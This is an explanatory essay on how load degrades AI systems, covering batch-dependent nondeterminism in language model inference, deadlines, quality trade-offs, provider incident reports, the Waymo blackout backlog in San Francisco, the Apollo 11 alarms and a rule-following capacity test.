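A single request would leave most of the cores in a graphics processor (GPU) idle, so the serving software groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. The texts of different users don't mix, but the batch size affects how the software divides up the arithmetic. To produce a token, the model has to add up many long lists of numbers. In a large batch, one core can do a whole sum for one request, but in a small batch the software may split that sum among several cores and then combine their partial results, which changes the order of the additions.

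The order of addition matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then loses the second 4 the same way, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real processors keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller.

Such a difference usually has no effect, because the most probable token is far more probable than any other. When the top two tokens are almost equally probable, however, the difference can change which one the model picks. That token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so the texts can diverge completely.

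Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that sent Qwen3-235B 1,000 identical requests for information about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model was set to always pick the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

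Thinking Machines Lab argues that a server's output for the same request varies because the number of other people using the server changes, which changes the batch that the request is processed in. Engineers often blame the random order in which parallel cores finish, but the lab considers this mistaken because a server that receives exactly the same batch again will normally produce exactly the same output.

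### Different answers or worse ones

In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often load changes answers and whether it makes them worse. They gave two open models 1,319 school arithmetic problems at three levels of concurrency. They used SGLang to serve the models, with its standard settings, and the models again always picked the most probable token.

| Model | Correct, 8 at once | Correct, 64 at once | Correct, all 1,319 at once | Problems with changed text | Problems with changed answer |
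|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.71% | 93.93% | 94.01% | 790 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.69% | 94.92% | 94.62% | 484 | 16 |

The answers changed with load but did not get noticeably worse. Between the lowest and highest load, Qwen gained four correct answers and Llama lost one, so the new errors and the corrected ones roughly cancelled out. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

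These were short, easy problems. In a long agent run, one changed token could lead to a different plan and hours of different work. But rounding doesn't make wrong answers more likely, so there is no obvious reason to expect the new plan to be worse on average.

The effect still matters when someone investigates an error. An engineer who repeats a request at night may not reproduce the wrong answer a user got on a busy afternoon, but that doesn't prove the user was mistaken. The effect also adds noise to load curves. About 2.5% of Qwen's answers changed between load levels only because of rounding, so a small dip at one level may be noise.

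### Batch-invariant computation

A server can avoid these changes by using batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For example, ordinary software might divide a list of 1,000 numbers into four pieces of 250 when it needs four cores, and into other pieces when it needs more or fewer. Batch-invariant software always uses the same piece size, such as 256, which would divide the list into three pieces of 256 and one of the remaining 232. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test this way, all 1,000 texts were identical.

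The method is slower because the fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch. An early version by Thinking Machines Lab took 42 seconds for a job that an ordinary server finished in 26 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the batch-invariant modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

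Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast routines are already batch-invariant, but results still vary because the software chooses among them according to the batch. Detent fixes the few values on which this choice depends. However, an engineer has to tune these values to the expected traffic. In one test with long documents, Detent took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for chats as with settings tuned for that test.

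Batch invariance only keeps the text the same. A busy server can still deliver that text too late.

### When a late answer is a wrong answer

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, simulated a laboratory in which a model must accept or reject a sample before the next step is due. If no valid answer arrives in time, the system rejects the sample. They ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU with a 45-second deadline and sent it 8 or 56 requests at once.

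| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning answers valid and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Mean arrival of reasoning answers | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Speed of each reasoning answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Output of the whole server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Direct answers on time | 100% | 100% |

At the higher load, one reasoning answer in 72 met the deadline. The GPU's total output, the usual measure of a server's performance, was three times what it was at the lower load.

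An answer of *n* tokens that starts after *t*₀ seconds and grows by *r* tokens per second meets a deadline of *s* seconds only if

*n* ≤ *r*(*s* − *t*₀)

With the average timings in this test, the longest answer that could arrive in time fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600. The median reasoning answer at the higher load was about 1,260 tokens long. Answers without reasoning had seven tokens and arrived after 14.2 seconds on average, so load put them at little risk of arriving late.

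The figure of 56 requests isn't a general limit. Simultaneous bursts strain a server more than ordinary traffic does, and 56 simulated laboratories working at their own pace, without reasoning, did not fully load the same GPU. Commercial providers also have far more hardware.

Lateness counts as an error here because the system acts when the deadline passes. In one example, a sample of optical fibre was good with a probability of 99.98%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly decided to accept it after some reasoning. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the answer came too late and the system rejected the sample, as if the model had answered "reject". A slow server or a queue of requests to human staff can therefore cause wrong actions even when every answer is correct. If the log records only the rejection, the operator won't know that the server was the cause.

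The late answers may also be the most useful ones, because Haiku reasoned longest about the cases where reasoning helped most. Barazandeh and colleagues recorded Haiku's answers to 1,200 such decisions, sent one at a time, and checked which would have met a deadline of 2.1 seconds. On a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 point and accepting a bad one loses 1, the answers that arrived on time were worth 0.05 points more than rejecting, and the late ones were worth 0.25 points more.

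Reporting accuracy and punctuality separately is risky. In a test by Barazandeh and colleagues, 45% of the answers were on time, and the average answer was worth 0.16 points. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of about 0.07 points per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023, a third as much. Even when they compared only similar cases, the prediction was twice the actual gain. A load test for a system with deadlines should therefore score the action the system finally takes.

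### Trading quality for speed

A provider with too little capacity can answer late, refuse some requests, or use less computation per answer. It can reduce computation by using a smaller model, allowing less reasoning, or approximating some of the calculations.

*ARGUS* (Agarwal, Mitra and Iqbal, 2025) describes a system that does this for image generation. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in, for example, 50 steps. Argus can save time by using a smaller generator, or by starting from a half-finished image stored from a similar request. Skipping 20 of the 50 steps this way saves 40% of the work.

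Argus estimates how much approximation each image request can tolerate without a visible loss of quality. As demand rises, it runs more of its GPUs at faster settings and, when necessary, moves requests to settings faster than its estimates support. Many images look just as good, but in one example, a dog that the user asked for disappears when the generator skips 20 steps. The user can see that the dog is missing but cannot tell that the skipped steps caused this.

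Compared with other serving systems, Argus achieved up to 40% more throughput and 10% higher image quality, and it missed a tenth as many latency targets. Those systems also struggle with peaks in demand, and some use shortcuts too, so the comparison doesn't show that Argus's images are as good at busy times as at quiet ones. Agarwal and colleagues count an image as good enough if its automatic quality score is above 90% of the best available score. They tested Argus on recorded traffic, including some from a commercial image service. Their results show that trading image quality for speed under heavy load is practical, but they don't show how many services do it.

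A language model can save time by reasoning less. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered its coding tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Anthropic's tests had found only slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, and a message in the program explained the change. Users still complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The company attributes the change to slow responses rather than crowded servers, but a provider short of capacity could do the same.

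### Complaints about busy hours

Some users suspect that providers secretly make such trades whenever demand is high. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, cite an online discussion of whether ChatGPT gets worse under load. They asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025. They report daily and weekly rhythms that account for about 20% of the variation in the average scores, with a range of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

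This is weak evidence. The study covered one question and one model, and Tschisgale and Wulff say they did not show that server load was the cause. The rhythms may not be real. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give averages of ten scores a standard deviation of about 0.082, and the published figures imply an actual value of about 0.083. The analysis also tested about 87 frequencies separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four would be expected to pass by chance, compared with the six that passed.

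*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a smaller test, in which GPT-4.1 did the same data analysis task on five days, including a weekend. It responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but its average results stayed fairly stable. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect on quality.

The best-documented complaints concern Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirms that answers had become worse for some users and attributes this to three infrastructure bugs. It also says the company would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load".

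The first bug sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8% of the model's requests, to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers. Two days later, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The second bug came from misconfigured servers and could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

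The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

In its statement, Anthropic denies lowering quality on purpose. Load could still lower it by accident, since batch size depends partly on how many people are using the server. Anthropic doesn't report whether the third bug was more common at busy hours. The users who complained were right that quality had fallen, and nothing in the account supports the suspicion that Anthropic did it deliberately. But Anthropic wrote the account, and outsiders can't inspect the servers.

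A provider can overlook such bugs for weeks. Users began to report problems in early August, but Anthropic did not begin investigating until late August. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the mixture of symptoms did not indicate a single cause. In spring 2026, the company's tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported with the coding tool.

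### What an outsider can check

Providers publish status pages of current and past incidents, but customers can seldom tell from them whether answers got worse. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. In the first notice, OpenAI listed three affected services and promised an update, but did not specify whether answers were slow, missing or wrong. The page also combines availability figures across all models, customer tiers and types of error, so customers can't see the availability of a single model.

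In September 2025, Anthropic posted a more useful notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on its status page. It named the affected models and gave the dates of two bugs, the first of which had lasted a month. Anthropic had already fixed both bugs, so an operator could use the notice to decide which old work to check again, but not to take over from the models while the bugs were active.

Industry records mostly cover failures that are easy to detect. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents at Microsoft. About 74% produced a general server error and another 10% a timeout. These figures don't show that worse answers are rare, because a fluent wrong answer triggers neither an error nor a timeout. Load tests can have the same gap. Abdelfattah, Tirumalai and colleagues (2026), in *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model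 Serving Systems at Scale*, describe how Meta finds the highest request rate a model can sustain. The system measures delays, throughput and errors, but not the quality of the answers.

Outsiders can test the models' answers. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) gave leading models about 100 small tasks once a day, for around $50 a run. Over two weeks in August 2026, daily scores varied enough to change the ranking, but no model steadily improved or declined. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The change may explain the dip, but the dip may also be due to chance.

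*GardenBench* can't test the complaint about busy hours because it runs at the same time every day. It also counts an answer that takes more than five minutes as a failure, so a slower server can lower the score even if the answers are no worse. An outsider testing the complaint would have to put the same questions to a fixed model version at busy and quiet hours, and record delays separately from errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 94% to 92%, they would need about 2,500 independent answers for each period.

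Even if customers find a clear difference, they can't tell what caused it, because they can't see the batch size, the hardware, or whether the provider has substituted a cheaper version of the model. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest running the same test on a local model, on a server nobody else uses, where any rhythm caused by load should disappear. If the model is open, the software is batch-invariant, and the provider discloses its exact setup, anyone with the same hardware and settings can repeat a request and compare the output bit for bit. With a closed model, customers can measure whether quality falls at busy hours, but they have to rely on the provider to explain why.

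## Incidents in which load reached the system and its human backup

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis had a procedure for dark signals and could request confirmation from staff that it was safe to cross. Too many taxis needed help at once, and taxis stood still at intersections across the city while they waited for confirmation.

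### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

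The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars coped well. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) reports that requests rose far above their usual number at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

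Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two stops per car, though some reports misread the figure as more than 1,500 stalled taxis. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo also says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It has not published how many requests its staff received or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't reconstruct the backlog.

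The known failure was delay, since nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the assistants gave wrong answers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for the city. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another stalled car delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

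The backlog doesn't explain every case. At 2:20 pm, well before requests surged, a Waymo was in the way of firefighters at the burning substation. SFMTA also concedes that city records often don't distinguish the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose the staff can clear 16 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises the number they receive to 40, the backlog grows by 24 a minute. After ten minutes, 240 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes (240 ÷ 16), even though the staff are still clearing 16 a minute.

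In practice the growth slows, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the 40 requests a minute come from 800 cars, each needing help once every 20 minutes of driving. When *q* cars are waiting, only (800 − *q*)/20 new requests arrive per minute, so the backlog grows by 24 − *q*/20 cars per minute until it levels off at 480.

| Minutes after the surge begins | Waiting, if 40 requests a minute keep coming | Waiting, if stopped cars send no new requests | Wait for the last car in the second case |
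|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 106 | 7 min |
| 10 | 240 | 189 | 12 min |
| 30 | 720 | 373 | 23 min |
| 60 | 1,440 | 456 | 29 min |

By the time the backlog levels off, three in five cars are stopped and only 16 new requests arrive each minute. A manager who watched only the incoming requests would think the surge was nearly over. The number of cars waiting, or the age of the oldest request, would be a better warning.

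A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If new requests fell back to 10 a minute when 240 were waiting, the staff would reduce the backlog by only six a minute and need 40 minutes to clear it. This may partly explain why San Francisco received most reports of stalled Waymos between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended its service, although collecting stranded cars also takes time.

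The order in which staff answer requests matters too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before another could. If staff treat each request separately, they may spend time on a car that has nowhere to go. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Smith also raises the possibility that cars lost their wireless connections, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's filing mentions only the volume of requests.

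### One event that loads the cars and their backup

On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble at unrelated times. If requests were independent and averaged 10 a minute, a minute with 40 of them would occur less than once in a trillion minutes. A company that based its staffing on ordinary days could therefore believe it had plenty of staff. In a blackout, the requests aren't independent, because the same event puts hundreds of cars in front of dark traffic signals.

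The blackout also made more work for the people who normally help with stalled cars. According to SFMTA, emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose from a daily average of 507 to 801. Most of these calls were unrelated to Waymo. Firefighters were freeing people from lifts and checking building alarms, and some also had to move taxis. Waymo's facilities lost power too, which is why the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm.

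Shared load undermines a common argument for human backup, that the system and its backup will rarely fail at the same time. Suppose a system needs its backup on one day in 100, and the backup is unavailable on one day in 100. If the two are independent, they coincide on one day in 10,000. If the same events cause both, they coincide on one day in 100, and an estimate that multiplies the two rates is too low by a factor of 100.

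KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. The figure is hard to interpret because the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says this ratio was among the details Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March. Experiments can test how many machines one person can supervise, but a ratio that works when a few cars need help may fail when most of them do.

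### Koopman's reading and Waymo's changes

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing assistance at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems. In the invented example, stopping all new requests after two minutes would have left 48 waiting, or three minutes' work, while stopping them after ten minutes would have left 15 minutes' work.

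Waymo's account mostly supports this reading, since Waymo also blames the backlog. But the design of the cars contributed, because they generated the requests and some waited for answers in live traffic. According to Smith, if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than the one usually claimed for robotaxis.

Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and means they need confirmation less often. In the example, requests would have to fall by more than 60%, from 40 a minute to fewer than 16, for the staff to keep up. Waymo also added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner. SFCTA reports that the company has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage for urgent problems. Waymo told the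 hearing that it can bring in more remote assistants when demand rises, but did not say how many staff it had added.

Marking a region as blacked out would do little to reduce the requests cars might make after an earthquake for help with blocked roads or damaged bridges. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should demand some proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

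### What regulators did in 2026

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to say how many cars had stalled at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. In February, San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with public agencies.

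The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The rules also set training standards for remote staff and allow the DMV to limit the size of a company's fleet when safety requires it.

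The 30-second rule addresses delays like the dispatcher's 53-minute wait, but not a car's wait for a remote assistant. The DMV's summary mentions no maximum wait for such requests and no test of how many the staff can handle at once, although Waymo exceeded that limit in December.

The CPUC did less. Its staff asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. Staff considered this objection outside the scope of their review and left the safe operation of the cars to the DMV (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). In September, the CPUC published a proposed decision in its wider rulemaking (California Public Utilities Commission,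 *Track 1A Decision*, 2026). It covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, but not disaster planning.

### Other surges, and how often they happen

Waymo's hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, while San Francisco's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. SFMTA says the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

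Two later incidents also affected several cars at once. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that heavy traffic during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 trapped some Waymos until their batteries ran out and they had to be towed. The mayor then asked the state for standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). In November, a storm left several cars unable to get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service in the city, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026). The reports do not establish that remote assistants were overloaded in either incident, so both are evidence that one event can disable many cars, but only the hotline case is evidence that it can also overload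 the staff.

Incidents can prove that a mechanism occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often. Nobody publishes a count of the surges that Waymo's staff handled without trouble, though the company's remark about smaller outages implies there were some. A taxi that blocks a junction also gets far more attention than a silent failure.

California's new rules may provide better figures. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying for its first deployment permit for fully driverless cars to report every immobilisation of the previous 12 months, along with the miles its cars drove in testing. Regulators could then calculate the number of immobilisations per mile. To work out how that rate changes with load, they would also need to know how many cars were out and how many requests were open at the time of each immobilisation.

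### The Apollo 11 alarms

The computer that guided Apollo 11 to the Moon in July 1969 also became overloaded, but it displayed an alarm, and the people supervising it had already decided what to do. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, Don Eyles (2004) traces the overload to a faulty radar connection that took up about 13% of the computer's time. If the computer was otherwise busy 90% of the time, for example, it would have needed 103%. Unfinished jobs kept their places in memory until there was no room for new ones, according to Discover's *Apollo 11's 1202 Alarm Explained*.

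The computer then displayed a 1201 or 1202 alarm, restarted its software and dropped low-priority work so that the landing could continue. Engineers call this load shedding, which means dropping, delaying or refusing some work so that the rest gets done reliably. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) lists five such alarms in less than five minutes of the descent.

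The astronauts did not know what the alarm number meant, but the controllers on Earth did because of a simulation 15 days earlier. According to Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019), Steve Bales and Jack Garman had gone through every possible computer error after the simulation and decided which ones required them to abort the landing. Garman had written the alarms and the correct responses on a sheet of paper. When the alarm came, Bales was responsible for guidance and Garman was supporting him, and the landing went ahead.

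Waymo had no automatic alert for a surge in requests about dark signals until after the blackout, and it suspended service almost an hour after the surge began. Its requests were also harder to rank than Apollo's small set of jobs, which programmers could rank before the flight. A car's request may become urgent only when an ambulance arrives behind it, so Waymo's staff need to know where each stopped car is and whom it is blocking.

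## How to measure a load limit

Waymo found out during a blackout that its remote staff could not keep up. A developer can find a system's load limit in advance by overloading it in a test where failures do no harm. The steps are simple, but a reliable result takes many trials, and a limit measured in one setting may not hold in another.

### From the unit to the limit

Suppose a company wants to know how many invoices a model can process in one prompt. The developer first defines the unit of load as one invoice and success as getting the amount due right. A program, rather than a judge model, should check the results, since load can also affect the judge.

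The next step is to hold the difficulty fixed. The invoices in large batches must be no longer or messier than those in small batches, and the model version, request wording and effort setting must stay the same.

The developer then raises the number of invoices, for example by repeatedly doubling it from 10 to 320, until the model fails most of the time. A developer who stops while 90% of the amounts are still right can't tell whether accuracy would keep falling gradually or soon drop sharply.

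The model should also process each invoice alone, several times, to separate the effect of load from the difficulty of the invoice. Comparing the same invoices with and without load also removes chance differences between batches, which is why Chang and colleagues ran each coding task in two sessions.

The last steps are to fit a curve to the results and read off the limit. Suppose the model gets 97% of 300 invoices right with 40 in each prompt, and 90% of 300 right with 80. Developers often use a logistic curve, which here assumes that each doubling of the load divides the odds of success by the same factor. On this curve, the limit for 95% success is about 53 invoices per prompt. This limit is uncertain because another 300 invoices would give slightly different rates. If the trials are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 43 to 67.

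A server test follows the same steps, with requests per second as the load. In the Meta system that Abdelfattah and colleagues describe, the tester can try a series of fixed rates or repeatedly halve the range that contains the limit. The system sends requests at the chosen rate even if earlier answers are late, because waiting for each answer would slow the requests whenever the server slowed down, and the test would miss part of the delay. Without this feature, the average error of the system's capacity estimates rose from 5.2% to 18.7%.

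### A test made of checked replacements

Kutomanov's word-replacement test illustrates the procedure. The model applies rules such as replacing *lake* with *stone* throughout a text of random nouns, and must change nothing else. Each noun is a single token. No replacement word appears in the original text, so one rule can't trigger another. A program can determine the right word at every position, so each word that needs replacing is a separate trial with a clear result.

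The experimenter can vary the length of the text, the number of rules and the density, which is the share of different words that need replacing. In October 2026, Kutomanov published a measurement of GPT-4o mini with 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials. The texts had 20 to 10,240 words, and the lists had 1 to 256 rules. The measurement took less than six hours and would cost about $6 at OpenAI's prices.

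Kutomanov analyses the results using the odds of a correct replacement. A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, of 2.94. Each kind of load lowers the logit. Doubling the number of rules, for instance, lowers it by about 0.43, which cuts the odds by about a third. Kutomanov first estimates these losses separately for each range of load, such as 5 to 8 rules or 9 to 16, and then draws a smooth curve through them, so that the shape of the curve comes from the data.

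Some requests are harder than others at the same load, so the statistical model also adjusts the odds of an error up or down for each request. For GPT-4o mini, the odds were about 11 times as high on a request one standard deviation harder than the typical one. If GPT-4o mini made errors on 1% of the replacements in a typical request, it would make them on about 10% in the harder one.

### Instruction capacity as an inverse problem

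Kutomanov's instruction capacity is the number of rules at which a model has a given success rate, whereas a prediction usually starts from a load and gives a success rate. Pharmacologists solve the same inverse problem when they look for the dose at which half of patients respond to a drug. Kutomanov calls the full set of curves and capacities for one language model its passport.

The calculation needs fixed values for the other loads. Kutomanov sets them as low as possible, at the start of an answer to a short text with few words to replace, where the fitted logit is 18.81. Hard requests lower the average more than easy ones raise it, so for 95% of replacements to succeed across all requests, a typical request has to reach a logit of 4.97, or 99.3% correct. That leaves a reserve of 13.84, which runs out at the 37 or 38 rules reported earlier, with a margin of error of five or six. If every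 word needs replacing, only about 4.6 of the reserve remains for the rules, so the capacity falls to 18 or 19.

GPT-4o mini's capacity of 37 or 38 rules is calculated by adding up the losses of all the rules on the list, which come to about 11 for their positions and 2.2 for the length of the list. Kutomanov points out that this capacity is not the number of rules with which the model gets 95% of replacements right. The logit for a single replacement is lowered only by the losses for its own rule's position and the list's length. By the published formulas, the last of 37 rules would lose about 2.8 and still have a logit of 16, far above the required 4.97. The capacity is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding when an operator should step in. A limit for operators has to come from the fitted curves, for a stated text length, density and position in the answer.

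The starting point is also hypothetical. If 37 rules apply to only one in 16 of the different words, the text needs at least 592 words, but text length begins to lower the logit at roughly 274 words. A logit of 18.81 means about one error in 150 million replacements. Kutomanov could not have observed so low a rate in 642,430 trials and obtained it by extending the fitted curves.

### Three kinds of error

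The October test checked whether the right replacement was in the right place, but did not check words that should have stayed the same. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the published answers and found that GPT-4o mini often changed these words too. Of the answers that kept their lines intact but had such a change, 66% had every required replacement right, so the test missed their errors completely.

In November, Kutomanov published a new analysis that matches each answer with the correct text word by word and separates three kinds of error. In this invented example, the only rule is to replace *lake* with *stone*.

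| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | lake cab luck lake |
| Correct answer | stone cab luck stone |
| Loss of place | stone luck stone |
| Wrong execution | lake cab luck stone |
| Unwanted change | stone stone luck stone |

At most 16% of the failures counted in October were wrong replacements made in the right place. The rest occurred because the model lost its place or because the old scoring could not match the lines correctly. When GPT-4o mini kept its place, it broke a rule in 5% of trials.

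At a given text length and density, the number of rules had no detectable effect on whether GPT-4o mini lost its place. But in the October analysis, each doubling of text length multiplied the odds that it lost its place by about 11. A user whose model skips lines should therefore try shorter texts before removing rules.

### Why the level moved from 95% to 50%

The October paper gives capacities at 95% and 50%, while the November paper gives them only at 50%. Kutomanov had found that requests differ more at some loads than at others. This affects the 95% level, because the more requests differ, the higher a typical request's chance of success has to be for the average to reach 95%. In GPT-4o mini, the logit of that chance had to be between 3.0 and 5.5, depending on the load.

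A 95% capacity therefore also depends on the load at which one measures the differences between requests. In one version of the calculation, Kutomanov estimated how long an answer could get, if every word needed replacing, before unwanted changes became too common. The estimate was 5,071 words using differences averaged over all numbers of rules, but 1.9 words using the differences for a single rule. A 50% capacity doesn't have this problem because, when a typical request succeeds half the time, the success rates of a harder request and an equally easier one average 50%, however large the difference in difficulty.

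The 50% figure is more stable but much less useful, since no operator would accept a system that is wrong half the time. It also doesn't show where the 95% limit lies. Suppose the success rates of two models both fall to 50% at 36 rules. If the logit of the success rate falls by 3 for the first model and by 1 for the second each time the number of rules doubles, the first model's 95% limit is 18 rules and the second's is about five.

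METR, a research organisation, has a similar problem with its time horizons, which state how long a task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a question about why it does not report a 99% level. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that even the 80% figures are about ten times too high because METR's statistical model does not account for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

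### Seven models compared

| Model | Instruction capacity at 50%, rules (95% interval) | Answer length at which rule execution falls to 50%, words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 (32.8–40.4) | 18,382* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 (29.8–39.4) | 842 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 (20.9–26.4) | 169,628* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 (15.3–23.2) | 4,524 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 (15.8–18.1) | 39,459 |
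| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 (13.4–15.9) | 932 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 (8.0–12.6) | 197 |

An asterisk marks a value beyond the measured range, which Kutomanov calculated by extending the curve.

The models' ranking depends on whether load is measured by the number of rules or the length of the answer. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni has almost as high a rule capacity as GPT-4o mini, but its rule execution declines much sooner in a long answer. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has the lowest capacity, yet within the measured range the number of rules hardly affected how well it carried them out, which is further evidence that capacity is not a simple count of the rules a model can follow.

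These results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Most of the seven are small or low-cost models, and GPT-4o mini, which ranked first, dates from July 2024. Kutomanov estimates that a full measurement of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $9,500 and take 112 hours, though later measurements could cost a tenth as much once the shapes of the curves are known.

One person designed the test, ran it and analysed the results. Sarkar's reanalysis shows the value of publishing the data, but nobody outside can repeat that reanalysis for the three Nemotron models, because NVIDIA's terms forbid Kutomanov from publishing the models' answers. Kutomanov also keeps secret the method for choosing which loads to test.

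Some results remain unexplained, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite keeping its place better in longer texts. In October, Kutomanov wrote that such an improvement under load would be a reason to look for a mistake in the statistical model. The November paper allows curves to rise but does not settle why they do.

### How many trials certainty takes

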